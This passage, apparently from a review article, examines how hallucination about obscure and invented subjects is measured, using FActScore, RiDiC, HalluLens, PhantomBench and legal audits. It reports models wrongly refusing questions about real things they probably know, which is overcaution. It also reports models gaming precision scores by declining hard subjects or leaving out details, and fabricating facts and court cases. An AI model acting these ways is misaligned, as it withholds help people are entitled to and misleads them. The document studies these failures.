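**Wording.** Rewording a question can change the answer, as in Isaac Barrow's case. But when Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed the article with more natural versions, they found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. Both findings can hold because rewording can help with some facts and hurt with others, leaving the average unchanged. Reversing a question had a clearer effect. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts in the article's order and 74% in reverse. Models had no such difficulty when the reversed questions were multiple choice, so they could recognize answers they failed to produce.

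The rest of the prompt also affects error rates. Sun and colleagues included two worked examples in their standard prompt. When they replaced one with an example of the same type as the question, ChatGPT's overall error rate in the tail rose from 10.5% to 20.2%, while its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 15.4%. The new example apparently made the model more likely to answer. In a separate check of 150 questions, removing the "unsure" option raised ChatGPT's overall error rate by 13 points. These effects can be larger than the difference between head and tail, so error rates from tests with different prompts are not directly comparable.

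**Relation type.** Some answers are easier to guess than others. Mallen and colleagues found that models could accurately name the country a place is in, however obscure the place was, probably because its name gives a clue. When asked what colour something is, they often answered "red". Accuracy depended much more on popularity for questions about directors and authors, which are harder to guess. In FactNet, GPT-4o's error rate on English facts was 34% for dates but 13% for locations. A tail with more location questions than the head could therefore look easier. Head-to-Tail avoids this by using each question template equally often in all three bands.

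Accuracy seems to depend less on how common the relation is. When Sun and colleagues sorted the DBpedia questions by how common their relations were, GPT-4 was 6 points more accurate on the common relations, but ChatGPT was 4 points more accurate on the rare ones.

**Ambiguous names.** An obscure subject often shares its name with a famous one. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The answer was Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. The year in that question made clear which book was meant. PopQA's templates contain only the name, so a model asked about the director of an obscure film may reasonably answer for a famous film with the same title. This would be marked as an error on a rare subject, although the question was ambiguous. The reverse is less likely, because few people or models would assume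 that a shared title refers to the obscure work.

**Errors in the answer key.** PopQA accepts only the answers listed in Wikidata. If an obscure film had two screenwriters and Wikidata lists one, a model that names the other gets no credit. Such gaps are probably more common for obscure subjects, whose entries attract fewer editors. FactNet's supporting passages were also less reliable in smaller languages. Human checkers found 93.8% correct in Tier 1 and 88.3% in Tier 3. These figures do not measure errors in the answer key, because the researchers scored answers against the Wikidata value rather than the passage, but they suggest that the underlying data are harder to verify in Tier 3.

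Even small errors in the answer key can create a false gap between common (head) and rare (tail) facts. Suppose a model's true error rate is 30% on both, but the key is wrong for 2% of head questions and 10% of tail questions. If every correct answer to a question with a wrong key counts as an error, the measured error rates will be 31.4% and 37%. The model would appear to do almost six points worse on rare facts, although it knows both equally well.

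## Long answers about little-known subjects

People often ask a chatbot about a person or place in general rather than for a single fact. Testers usually check each claim in the answer separately and report claim precision, the share of claims that a reference source supports. Most of these tests follow a method that *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced.

### Checking one claim at a time

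Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages who varied in nationality, profession and fame. They prompted each model with "Tell me a bio of" and the person's name, and set aside any refusals to answer. A language model split each biography into claims containing one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the split. One sentence about Ylona Garcia's television appearances became eight claims, including that she had appeared in *ASAP* and that *ASAP* is a TV show.

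Other annotators checked each claim against English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. A model's score is the average claim precision of its biographies, whatever their length. The method weights every claim in a biography equally. It also assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself.

The original ChatGPT scored 58%. The published label counts imply that irrelevant claims stayed in the denominator, and leaving them out would raise the score to about 65%. Most of the irrelevant claims elaborated on an earlier unsupported claim, such as the claim that a programme was a TV show when Wikipedia had no record of Garcia appearing in it.

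Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker. It retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether each claim is true. The best version for each model tested came within two percentage points of the human score. It was less reliable on individual claims, but its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections largely cancelled out in the overall score.

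ChatGPT's claim precision was 80% for the best-known people and 16% for the least known. The researchers measured how well known someone was by the larger of two figures, mentions in a training corpus and Wikipedia page views, because either one alone could miss people. Claims were also less accurate near the end of a biography than near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies open with widely repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

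### Rivers, disasters and cars

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, applied the method to GPT-5 and two small open models, and controlled popularity more carefully. Their test, RiDiC, covers 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. For each class, they ranked every item with an English Wikipedia page by 2024 page views, then divided the ranking into a head, torso and tail, each with a third of the views. The head contained only 81 of the 40,914 rivers, including the Rio Grande and the Yangtze. The tail included the River Yare and the Pequonnock River.

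The researchers aimed to sample 100 subjects from the head, 200 from the torso and 700 from the tail of each class, spread evenly across regions where possible. Rivers and disasters had fewer than 100 head subjects, so they used all of them and added more from the tail. The head had only 20 disasters, so the average for that group is less certain than the others.

The models described each subject from memory, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, extracted and checked their claims. The table shows claim precision measured against each subject's Wikipedia page.

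| Model and class | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-5, disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| GPT-5, cars | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B, rivers | 58% | 42% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B, disasters | 72% | 70% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B, cars | 53% | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, rivers | 61% | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, disasters | 74% | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, cars | 58% | 49% | 35% |

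Precision fell from head to tail for every model and class. GPT-5 led the small models by more in the tail than in the head. For rivers, for example, its lead was 23 to 25 points in the tail and 13 to 16 in the head. On PopQA, by contrast, GPT-3's lead over a smaller model almost disappeared for the least popular subjects. Size may therefore help more with obscure subjects than it seemed to in 2022, although GPT-5 differs from the small models in much more than size. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these figures don't describe the strongest current models.

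In Chinese, GPT-5's precision was 45% to 50% on well-known subjects and 35% to 40% on little-known ones. These figures are low partly because the automatic checker scores Chinese text too low. When Braslavski and colleagues translated the human-checked FActScore claims and their evidence into Chinese, the automatic scores averaged almost 8 points below the human ones.

The researchers also compared the river lengths in the answers with Wikidata, which avoids judging each claim as simply supported or not. For rivers in the tail, GPT-5's lengths were off by an average of 17%, compared with 63% for Llama and 80% for Qwen. But Wikidata also has errors, such as listing the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia listed it as 156.

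Zhao and colleagues tested subjects from real conversations, ranging from Nigeria to Jeyam Driving School. They used web pages as evidence because many of the subjects had no Wikipedia page. They sorted the subjects into six groups by rarity, measured by the perplexity of their names. Models without web search gave far fewer answers with every claim supported when the names were rarer. All eight models compared also gave a smaller share of fully supported answers for subjects without a Wikipedia page. However, this measure counts declining to answer as a failure, so part of the drop may come from models declining more often. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

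### True claims that the source leaves out

"Not supported" can mean that the source contradicts a claim or that it doesn't mention it. This is a serious problem for rare subjects, since their sources contain the least information. Suppose a model makes 20 claims about a famous painter and 20 about an obscure one, and 16 are true in each case. If the famous painter's page confirms 15 of the true claims and the obscure painter's page confirms 8, claim precision is 75% for the famous painter and 40% for the obscure one, although the model was equally accurate about both.

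Min and colleagues tried to measure the effect of gaps in Wikipedia by searching the web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about rare people. They found support for three, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia did not mention. If one in ten of the unsupported claims about the least-known people were true, ChatGPT's precision for them would rise from 16% to about 24%. Thirty claims is a small sample, but even if 27% were true, about the highest share consistent with it, precision would be only 39%. These gaps therefore can't explain most of the fall from 80%.

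It could explain more of the gap for a stronger model, which makes fewer false claims. Braslavski and colleagues rechecked the RiDiC answers after adding the top ten Wikipedia search results to the evidence. The table shows how this changed GPT-5's claim precision.

| GPT-5 | Head, own page | Tail, own page | Gap | Head, with search | Tail, with search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 50% | 24 points | 66% | 53% | 13 points |
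| Disasters | 88% | 63% | 25 points | 76% | 62% | 14 points |
| Cars | 77% | 63% | 14 points | 67% | 59% | 8 points |

The gap between head and tail shrank by almost half, even though the answers were the same, mainly because precision fell in the head. The checker receives only the five paragraphs that rank as most relevant, so paragraphs from the additional pages probably displaced better ones from the subject's own page and led the checker to reject true claims. In the tail, the extra evidence did confirm some claims. GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought localized flooding, for example, and the checker accepted this only when it had the search results. The precision of the two small models rose by 1 to 5 points in the tail.

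Some researchers use a third label to separate claims that a source contradicts from claims it doesn't mention. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopaedia articles from memory. It started with the engineer Vannevar Bush and then wrote about the subjects that its articles linked to. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each article it checked and compared them with the subject's Wikipedia page. On average, the page supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and had too little evidence to judge 30.5%.

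If these labels are correct, the share of false claims could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Saeed and Razniewski's precision formula leaves out claims that Wikipedia can't settle, which in effect assumes they are as accurate as the rest, and would give a precision of about 98%. Min and colleagues' formula would give 68% because it counts all of those claims as errors. For subjects without a Wikipedia page, Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 selected websites. Where these sites had usable evidence, they supported 57.6% of the claims.

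The low refutation rate is also uncertain. A human reviewer checked 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 with each label, and classed only 24 claims as refuted. However, so many claims were labeled insufficient that the overall refutation rate would double if just 4% of them were really refuted.

A third label doesn't solve the problem of conflicting sources either. The checking instructions in *ElementCheck* (2026) use "not enough evidence" both for claims that the search results can't fully verify and for claims that they partly support and partly contradict. Conflicts may be common for obscure subjects. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) notes that evidence about rarely mentioned facts is often scattered across several documents, which may describe the same fact differently.

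Wikipedia also contains claims that its cited sources don't support. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) found that, in articles about people, the body of the article did not support 19.3% of the claims in the introduction, often because birth and death details appeared nowhere else. The cited sources did not support 26.5% of the claims in the body. These claims may be true, but a model that repeats them will be marked correct for statements that nobody has traced to a source.

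Web evidence fills some of the gaps, but not all. Zhao and colleagues reviewed every claim marked unsupported for 50 subjects and found that 19% to 27%, depending on the model, were not real mistakes. Either the search had missed the evidence or the checker had misread it. The researchers did not review the claims marked supported, so the number of false claims the checker accepted is unknown, and these percentages can't be used to correct the scores.

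Both tests also exclude many of the rarest subjects. Zhao and colleagues removed any subject for which they found no usable web page. Braslavski and colleagues removed very short Wikipedia articles and those that editors had marked as incomplete, which more than halved the number of eligible rivers. The checker would have had almost nothing to compare answers about the excluded subjects with. But a test limited to subjects with substantial articles leaves out people like the shopkeeper whose only record is an obituary.

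### Models that decline the difficult subjects

Claim precision covers only the answers a model gives, so a model can raise its score by declining the subjects it knows least about. Zhao and colleagues show how this affects a ranking by comparing models twice, first on every answer each model gave and then on only 5,891 subjects that all five of the leading models answered.

| Model | Subjects answered | Precision, all its answers | Precision, shared subjects | Answers with every claim supported, shared subjects |
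|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 93.4% | 93.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 92.3% | 95.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 92.1% | 93.4% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88% | 91.6% | 92.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 88.8% | 93.7% | 39.0% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision when each model was scored on all the subjects it answered, but GPT-4o was ahead on the subjects that every model answered. GPT-3.5 rose from last place to a tie with Haiku on this shared set, because answers about subjects that Haiku declined had lowered its score in the first comparison. The figures are slightly inconsistent, since Haiku's response rate implies that it answered about 5,750 subjects, but the shared set contains 5,891.

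Comparing models only on shared subjects is fairer but less informative about rare knowledge, because it drops about a quarter of the subjects, probably including many of the most obscure. A tester interested in obscure subjects would also want to know what GPT-3.5 wrote about the ones that Haiku declined.

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) count abstentions directly. They choose subjects at random from Wikidata and ask models for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. An automatic filter labels each response as an abstention, as aligned with the subject's Wikipedia description, or as a hallucination, meaning it seems to describe something else. A second check then looks for the three details in the aligned responses. The filter agreed with human judges in just under 80% of cases,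 so some accurate answers probably count as hallucinations.

Two small models had the same share of aligned responses but very different hallucination rates.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned responses | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Hallucinated responses | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Abstentions | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of attempts | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| Details wrong or missing in aligned responses | 52.5% | 51.7% |

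By these measures, Llama and Gemma had about the same amount of knowledge. Llama abstained on almost a third of the questions, while Gemma answered nearly all of them and produced about twice as many hallucinations. Robertson and colleagues calculate accuracy by awarding one point for each correct detail, up to three per question, and one point for an abstention. Llama scored 28.9% and Gemma 19.5%. Abstentions added about 10 percentage points to Llama's score and less than 1 to Gemma's, which accounts for the whole difference. The researchers weight accuracy by each question's estimated difficulty, which depends partly on the subject's popularity, but they don't report hallucination rates for rare subjects separately.

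### Length, vagueness and omitted detail

A model can also be selective within an answer. Suppose it makes 30 claims about a painter, and 9 of the first 10 and 12 of the remaining 20 are true. Its claim precision is 70%. If it had stopped after the first 10 claims, its precision would have been 90%, but the reader would have learned 9 true things instead of 21. Since later claims tend to be less accurate, this trade-off is probably common. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar claim precision in Min and colleagues' automatic evaluation, but GPT-4 averaged 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT averaged 37.

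In RiDiC, the models wrote almost as much about obscure subjects (the tail) as about famous ones (the head), so length does not explain the difference in precision between them. GPT-5 made an average of 30 claims about each river in the head and 27 about each in the tail. Its precision implies about 8 unsupported claims per answer in the head and 14 in the tail. A model that included only claims it could make accurately would have written much shorter answers about the tail.

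Vague claims are easier to support than exact ones. "She was born in the nineteenth century" is true of many more painters than "She was born in 1843", and each counts as one claim. Using FActScore, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* that models' error rates were especially high for numbers and dates. A model can therefore improve its precision by leaving them out, without getting any more facts right. Braslavski and colleagues could compare GPT-5's answer with Wikidata for 420 tail rivers and Qwen's for 507, so GPT-5 apparently omitted the length more often. Some of its advantage on river lengths may come from omitting those it was most likely to get wrong.

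Padding has a similar effect. When Zhao and colleagues split one answer about the University of Cambridge into claims, the list included both that the University of Cambridge is a university and that "It is a university." Such claims are nearly always true, so they raise the average, but they add nothing to what was in the question. An answer about an unfamiliar river can likewise earn credit for saying that it is a river.

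Zhao and colleagues report a stricter score, the share of answers in which every claim is supported. This score prevents padding from hiding an error, but it favors short answers even more than claim precision does, because each additional claim is another chance to fail. On the shared subjects, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku had the same precision, yet 39% of GPT-3.5's answers had no unsupported claims, compared with 33% of Haiku's. GPT-3.5's answers were shorter, averaging 22 claims to Haiku's 27, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

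To discourage omissions, a test has to specify what a good answer should include. Robertson and colleagues require three details and penalize a missing detail as much as a wrong one, so a model gains nothing by being vague. But their error rate for details then combines false statements with omissions, so it isn't a pure hallucination rate.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) separates the two by reporting factual recall alongside precision. It compiles a list of reference facts from documents retrieved for the question, and recall measures how well the answer covers them. Suppose the list for the painter has 12 facts. The short answer might cover 4 of them and the long one 9, giving recall of 33% and 75%, even though the short answer would have the higher precision. Min and colleagues describe a similar case, an accurate biography of Mary I of England that did not explain how she returned to the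 line of succession and became queen. They recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims with the precision score.

Recall is harder to compare between famous and obscure subjects. If the available documents contain only four facts about a local painter, an answer that gives three of them has a recall of 75%. An answer with twenty facts about Picasso might have a much lower recall because the documents contain many more facts about him. If an answer includes a true fact about the local painter that isn't in the documents, that fact earns no credit for recall, and the checker is likely to mark it as unsupported.

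## Questions about things that do not exist

A tester can invent a plausible name for a species, drug, place or event, confirm that nothing has that name, and ask a model about it. Any description the model gives must then be made up. If the question were about a real but obscure river, a checker who found no source for a claim couldn't tell whether the claim was false or merely unrecorded. The false acceptance rate is the share of questions about invented names that the model answers as if the thing were real.

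Each reply counts once, however much it invents. A reply that only calls an imaginary festival "well known" counts the same as one that lists its founder, its venue and ten years of headliners, because both treat the festival as real. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the HalluLens test, whose score measures failure to abstain rather than directly measuring fabricated statements.

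### The HalluLens tasks

Bang and colleagues built two sets of invented names. For the first, they swapped words between the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, which produced species such as *Penapis lusitanica*. They checked the results against the source databases and kept 2,000 of each kind. For the second, they used language models to invent names for businesses, events and products, such as a JetPrintIMIO printer. A model can often identify names it invented as fictional, so two models proposed names and a third combined them. The researchers kept 1,950 names for which a web search found nothing.

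They then asked 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, to describe each thing. Another model judged whether each reply treated the thing as real, and agreed with human judges on 95% of a sample.

| Model | Mixed names accepted | Brainstormed names accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 42% |
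| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 86% |

All 13 models accepted mixed names more often than brainstormed ones, although one passage in the paper's appendix states the reverse. Acceptance also varied by subject. GPT-4o accepted 91% of the invented bacteria but only 22% of the invented medicines, which may reflect caution about medical advice more than knowledge of drugs. Two Gemma 2 models refused to discuss medicines at all, which Bang and colleagues recorded as a false acceptance rate of 0%, yet both accepted almost nine in ten of the invented bacteria.

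### PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen (2026) automated the process on a larger scale in *PHANTOMBENCH*, which has 62,411 invented concepts in 17 categories. Of these, 36,901 are terms from medicine, science and law. The other 25,510 are names, mostly of events such as festivals, elections and strikes.

The researchers invented terms by joining pieces of real words and substituting the result for a word in a real term. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". They invented names by combining a phrase that recurs within a category, such as "Battle for", with a rarer word from the same category, such as "Wagner". They then searched Dolma, a public collection of training text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and discarded every concept whose exact wording appeared there.

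The main questions ask whether the concept exists, what it means, and when and where it arose or took place. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply abstained, counting "no, that doesn't exist" as abstaining. Jung and Gonen call the share of replies that did not abstain the hallucination rate, but it is the false acceptance rate. Six of the 21 models they tested answered questions about every concept.

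| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 14% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 11% | 9% | 11% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 14% | 9% | 14% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 25% | 13% | 21% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 51% | 24% | 39% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46% | 87% | 77% | 84% | 73% |

These figures are averages over categories, so 302 invented terms in one category count as much as 28,347 in another. Rates from different tests are also hard to compare. The same version of Mistral 7B accepted 86% of the names in HalluLens but 34% of the concepts in PhantomBench, where even its highest rate, for questions about meaning, was 51%.

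Jung and Gonen tested other models on samples of about 1,000 terms and 1,200 names. Larger models were not reliably better. When asked what the invented terms meant, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 accepted 26% of them, and the 70-billion-parameter version accepted 51%. Specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma 3 accepted 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. But a legal version of Mistral accepted 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship in 2025, accepted 35% of the terms when asked what they meant. The study includes no flagship model from 2026.

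The researchers also conclude that reasoning models, which "think" before answering, more often accept invented things as real. That comparison is weak because the models differ in other ways, and Gemma 3 12B, a non-reasoning model, had higher rates than any of the reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B seemed to improve when it reasoned for longer, but its rate covers only finished answers, and at the longer setting it finished only a quarter of its answers about where a term came from.

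Even when a model abstains, its reply can contain a hallucination. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found false or invented claims about related things in 11 of them. For example, when asked about an imaginary "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B wrote that it knew of no such event, then described a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

### Questions that presuppose existence

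The six models had an average false acceptance rate of 16% when asked whether a concept existed and 33% when asked what it meant. The question "Where did the Delta Air train crash happen?" presupposes that there was a crash, and Gemma 3 12B answered that it happened in North Tarrytown, New York.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) shows a similar effect for false claims. As questions presupposed the claims more strongly, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell from 73% to 16% with reasoning off. Qwen 3 8B's accuracy fell only from 80% to 55% with reasoning on.

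Presupposition can't explain everything, though. Asking when something happened presupposes its existence at least as strongly as asking what it is, yet the rate for dates averaged only 22%. Jung and Gonen suggest that dates leave less room for a plausible answer. Another possible reason is that their more detailed classification counts a reply as an abstention if the model treats the thing as real but declines to give the date.

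Asking a model directly whether a question's premise is sound doesn't always help. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B rated the soundness of questions from Reddit, giving an average score of 0.93 to those with sound premises and 0.84 to those with false ones. The false premises were mistakes that real people had made, which may be harder to spot than a nonsense name.

### Names that match or suggest something real

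Nobody can prove that an invented name doesn't match something real. PhantomBench includes a "Dock Hill miners' strike" and a "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", either of which could exist without appearing in Dolma, whose text ends in 2023. An exact search for its invented "Ava Tropical depression" would also miss a page about Tropical Depression Ava. HalluLens relied on a database of about 145,000 records for its mixed species names, but biologists have named well over a million species.

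Accidental matches between invented names and real things matter most when the measured rate is low. If 2% of the brainstormed names in HalluLens were real and Llama 3.1 405B described them correctly, they would account for nearly all of its 2.3% false acceptance rate, but they would make almost no difference to Mistral's 78%.

A stricter filter can introduce its own bias. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a web search for every made-up name, followed by a second check that removed anything the model couldn't correctly classify as real or made up. Four of the five things removed were made up. The second check suited a study of how a model's beliefs change, but in a test of false acceptance it would remove the errors the tester wants to count.

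An invented name can also become a less reliable test once it has been published. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team posted two blog entries and two mock research papers about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had made up. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. A peer-reviewed article later cited it as an emerging condition, as Osmanovic Thunström recounts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. A chatbot that describes bixonimania today may be repeating a bad source, which is a different failure from inventing a disease. Bang and colleagues generate new names for each run partly to avoid this problem.

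Some invented names also carry real information. *What's in a Name?* (2026) attaches real drug endings to nonsense stems, as in "dimicillin", modelled on ampicillin. Anyone who knows the ending would guess that dimicillin is an antibiotic. This is reasonable if the model makes clear that it is guessing, and PhantomBench counts such answers as abstentions. Describing dimicillin as an existing drug is a hallucination. Combined terms are harder to classify. PhantomBench lists "levamisole dermatitis" as non-existent, but levamisole is a real drug and a doctor might well use the phrase for a rash it caused, so describing a supposedly invented term is not always fabrication.

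### From invented concepts to rare real ones

Jung and Gonen propose PhantomBench as a substitute for tests of rare knowledge, for which reliable answers are scarce. They collected about 2,200 rare real concepts, with at most 15 matches in Dolma, and about 2,000 common ones, with at least 500. They put the same kinds of question to eight models and calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of model, kind of question, and type of concept (term or name). The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with those for rare concepts and at 0.322 with those for common ones. Most models also declined to answer in similar ways for invented and rare concepts, for instance by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a misspelling.

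This is good evidence that models which abstain more on invented concepts also abstain more on rare ones. But the two rates can differ. For example, a model could decline 90% of invented concepts and 50% of rare ones. More importantly, the comparison doesn't measure whether the answers about rare concepts were correct. A substantive answer about a concept that doesn't exist is always wrong, but one about a rare concept may be right, so the correlation can't give an error rate for rare knowledge.

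If a model can't distinguish an obscure festival from an imaginary one, training it to reject imaginary festivals will probably make it reject real ones too.

### Wrongful refusal

A test of invented names needs a matching set of rare real ones. For example, a tester could ask four models about 100 invented festivals and 100 obscure real ones.

| Model | Invented festivals accepted | Real festivals refused | Real festivals described correctly | Real festivals described wrongly |
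|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Q | 80 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| R | 10 | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| S | 10 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Model P refuses almost every unfamiliar name. Its false acceptance rate is 0%, but its wrongful refusal rate is 95%. Model Q accepts almost every unfamiliar name, including invented ones. Model R is much better at telling real festivals from invented ones, accepting 70 real festivals and 10 invented ones. Model S has the same two rates as R but gives twice as many wrong descriptions of real festivals, so a tester also has to check the answers.

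A model can also refuse a question about a real festival in different ways. If it replies "I don't know that festival", it is abstaining, which is wrong only in the sense that the model knew or should have known about the festival. If it replies "There is no such festival", it is hallucinating, because the statement is false. Both replies are correct for an invented festival, so a grader designed for invented names may not distinguish between them.

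*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) pairs each fictional thing with a real one of the same type. It takes the average probability of being real that a model gives the real things and subtracts the average for the fictional ones. It also reports both averages, because the difference can shrink either when the model gives real things lower probabilities or when it gives fictional things higher ones. The models gave the real things an average probability of about 95%, so few of them can have received low probabilities. A test of rare knowledge would also have to match the pairs by rarity.

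Published results suggest that models often wrongly decline questions about real things. In HalluLens, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest false acceptance rate, 7%, but declined 57% of short questions about facts on real Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o declined only 4% of them but accepted 42% of the invented names. A high refusal rate does not guarantee a low false acceptance rate, since Claude 3 Sonnet also declined 57% of the real questions and accepted 37% of the invented names. In PhantomBench, the three models with the lowest false acceptance rates also tended to abstain more on common concepts.

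The same model can often make both errors. GPT-OSS 20B, at its low reasoning setting, accepted 55% of PhantomBench's invented terms when asked what they meant. Robertson and colleagues found that it also declined 56% of their questions about real subjects. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the prompts differ, but testing for only one of these errors would have missed the other.

Newer models may be refusing more often. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on obscure real facts. Of the questions they did not answer correctly, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini answered 98–99% wrongly and refused the rest, while the small GPT-5 models answered only 3–4% wrongly and refused nearly all the others. The paper also suggests that some newer models refuse questions whose answers they probably know, since their predecessors answered more of the questions correctly.

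The harm from wrongful refusals depends on how often people ask about things that don't exist. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 real questions to chatbots and found false presuppositions of any kind in about 13. In one of their tests, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 92% of false presuppositions without using documents, but also rejected 26% of true ones. At those rates, and assuming one presupposition per question, it would catch 12 of the 13 false presuppositions in 100 questions and wrongly reject about 23 of the 87 true ones. When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by this mix of true and false presuppositions, simply answering the question scored better than any method designed to catch false ones.

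## Audits and observed cases in specialist fields

Lawyers, scientists, doctors and programmers often need details that appear in few texts, and acting on a wrong one can do damage. Researchers study these fields mainly through audits, in which they ask a model a planned set of questions, check the answers and calculate an error rate for those questions. Other people collect incidents, which are mistakes that someone noticed after relying on a model. These collections document the damage but leave out the answers that caused no trouble.

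### American case law

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked four models more than 800,000 questions about federal court cases, which they picked at random from the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals, and the district courts, where most federal cases start. Legal databases held the answers to many of the questions, such as which court decided a case or who wrote its opinion. GPT-4 got 58% of these wrong and Llama 2 got 88% wrong, with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 in between. The researchers counted the few abstentions as non-hallucinations, so these are overall error rates. All four models are long out of date, but the pattern of their errors is still informative.

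Every model did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Dahl and colleagues also measured the prominence of each Supreme Court case using PageRank, which is based on citations between cases and gives more weight to citations from heavily cited cases. Error rates fell as prominence rose. For every model except Llama 2, they fell sharply only above about the 90th percentile of prominence, so the well-known Supreme Court cases may have been little more than the top tenth.

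Other measures of a case's standing predicted the models' accuracy less well. The models did worst on the oldest and newest Supreme Court cases and best on those from 1953 to 1969. Among the courts of appeals, they did well on the circuits that include New York and California. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential, so a court's reputation is apparently a poor guide to what a model has learned about its cases.

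The models did best when asked whether a case existed, partly because they tended to say yes about any case, real or fake. In a separate test, Dahl and colleagues asked about dissenting opinions that real judges had never written. Llama 2 seemed to do very well because it rejected the false premise almost every time, but it often did so by claiming that the judge or the case did not exist. Those claims were also hallucinations, but the researchers scored the replies as successes.

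No database lists the answers to harder questions, such as what a case's central holding was. The researchers asked each of these questions twice, with some randomness in the model's answers, and used GPT-4 to check for contradictions, since two contradictory answers can't both be true. By this method, the models hallucinated on at least 63% of the questions about central holdings. The true rate could be higher because the method misses false answers that a model repeats. For example, GPT-4 consistently answered that litigation had ended with the Supreme Court's decision, even though the Court often sends cases back to a lower court.

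### Invented cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged. Most entries involve citations to cases that do not exist. The database has grown quickly.

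| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The first two counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases* (2025) and the last from Vaquill, a software vendor, which also reports that 1,492 of the cases were in the United States. The number of cases added per day nearly doubled after December 2025 and then stayed level. These dates show when Charlotin added the cases, not when the documents were filed.

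In June 2023, a New York judge imposed the $5,000 fine that Kalai and Vempala mention, in the case *Mata v. Avianca*. When the court questioned their citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The same month, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a self-represented man who had cited invented cases, and ordered him to pay costs.

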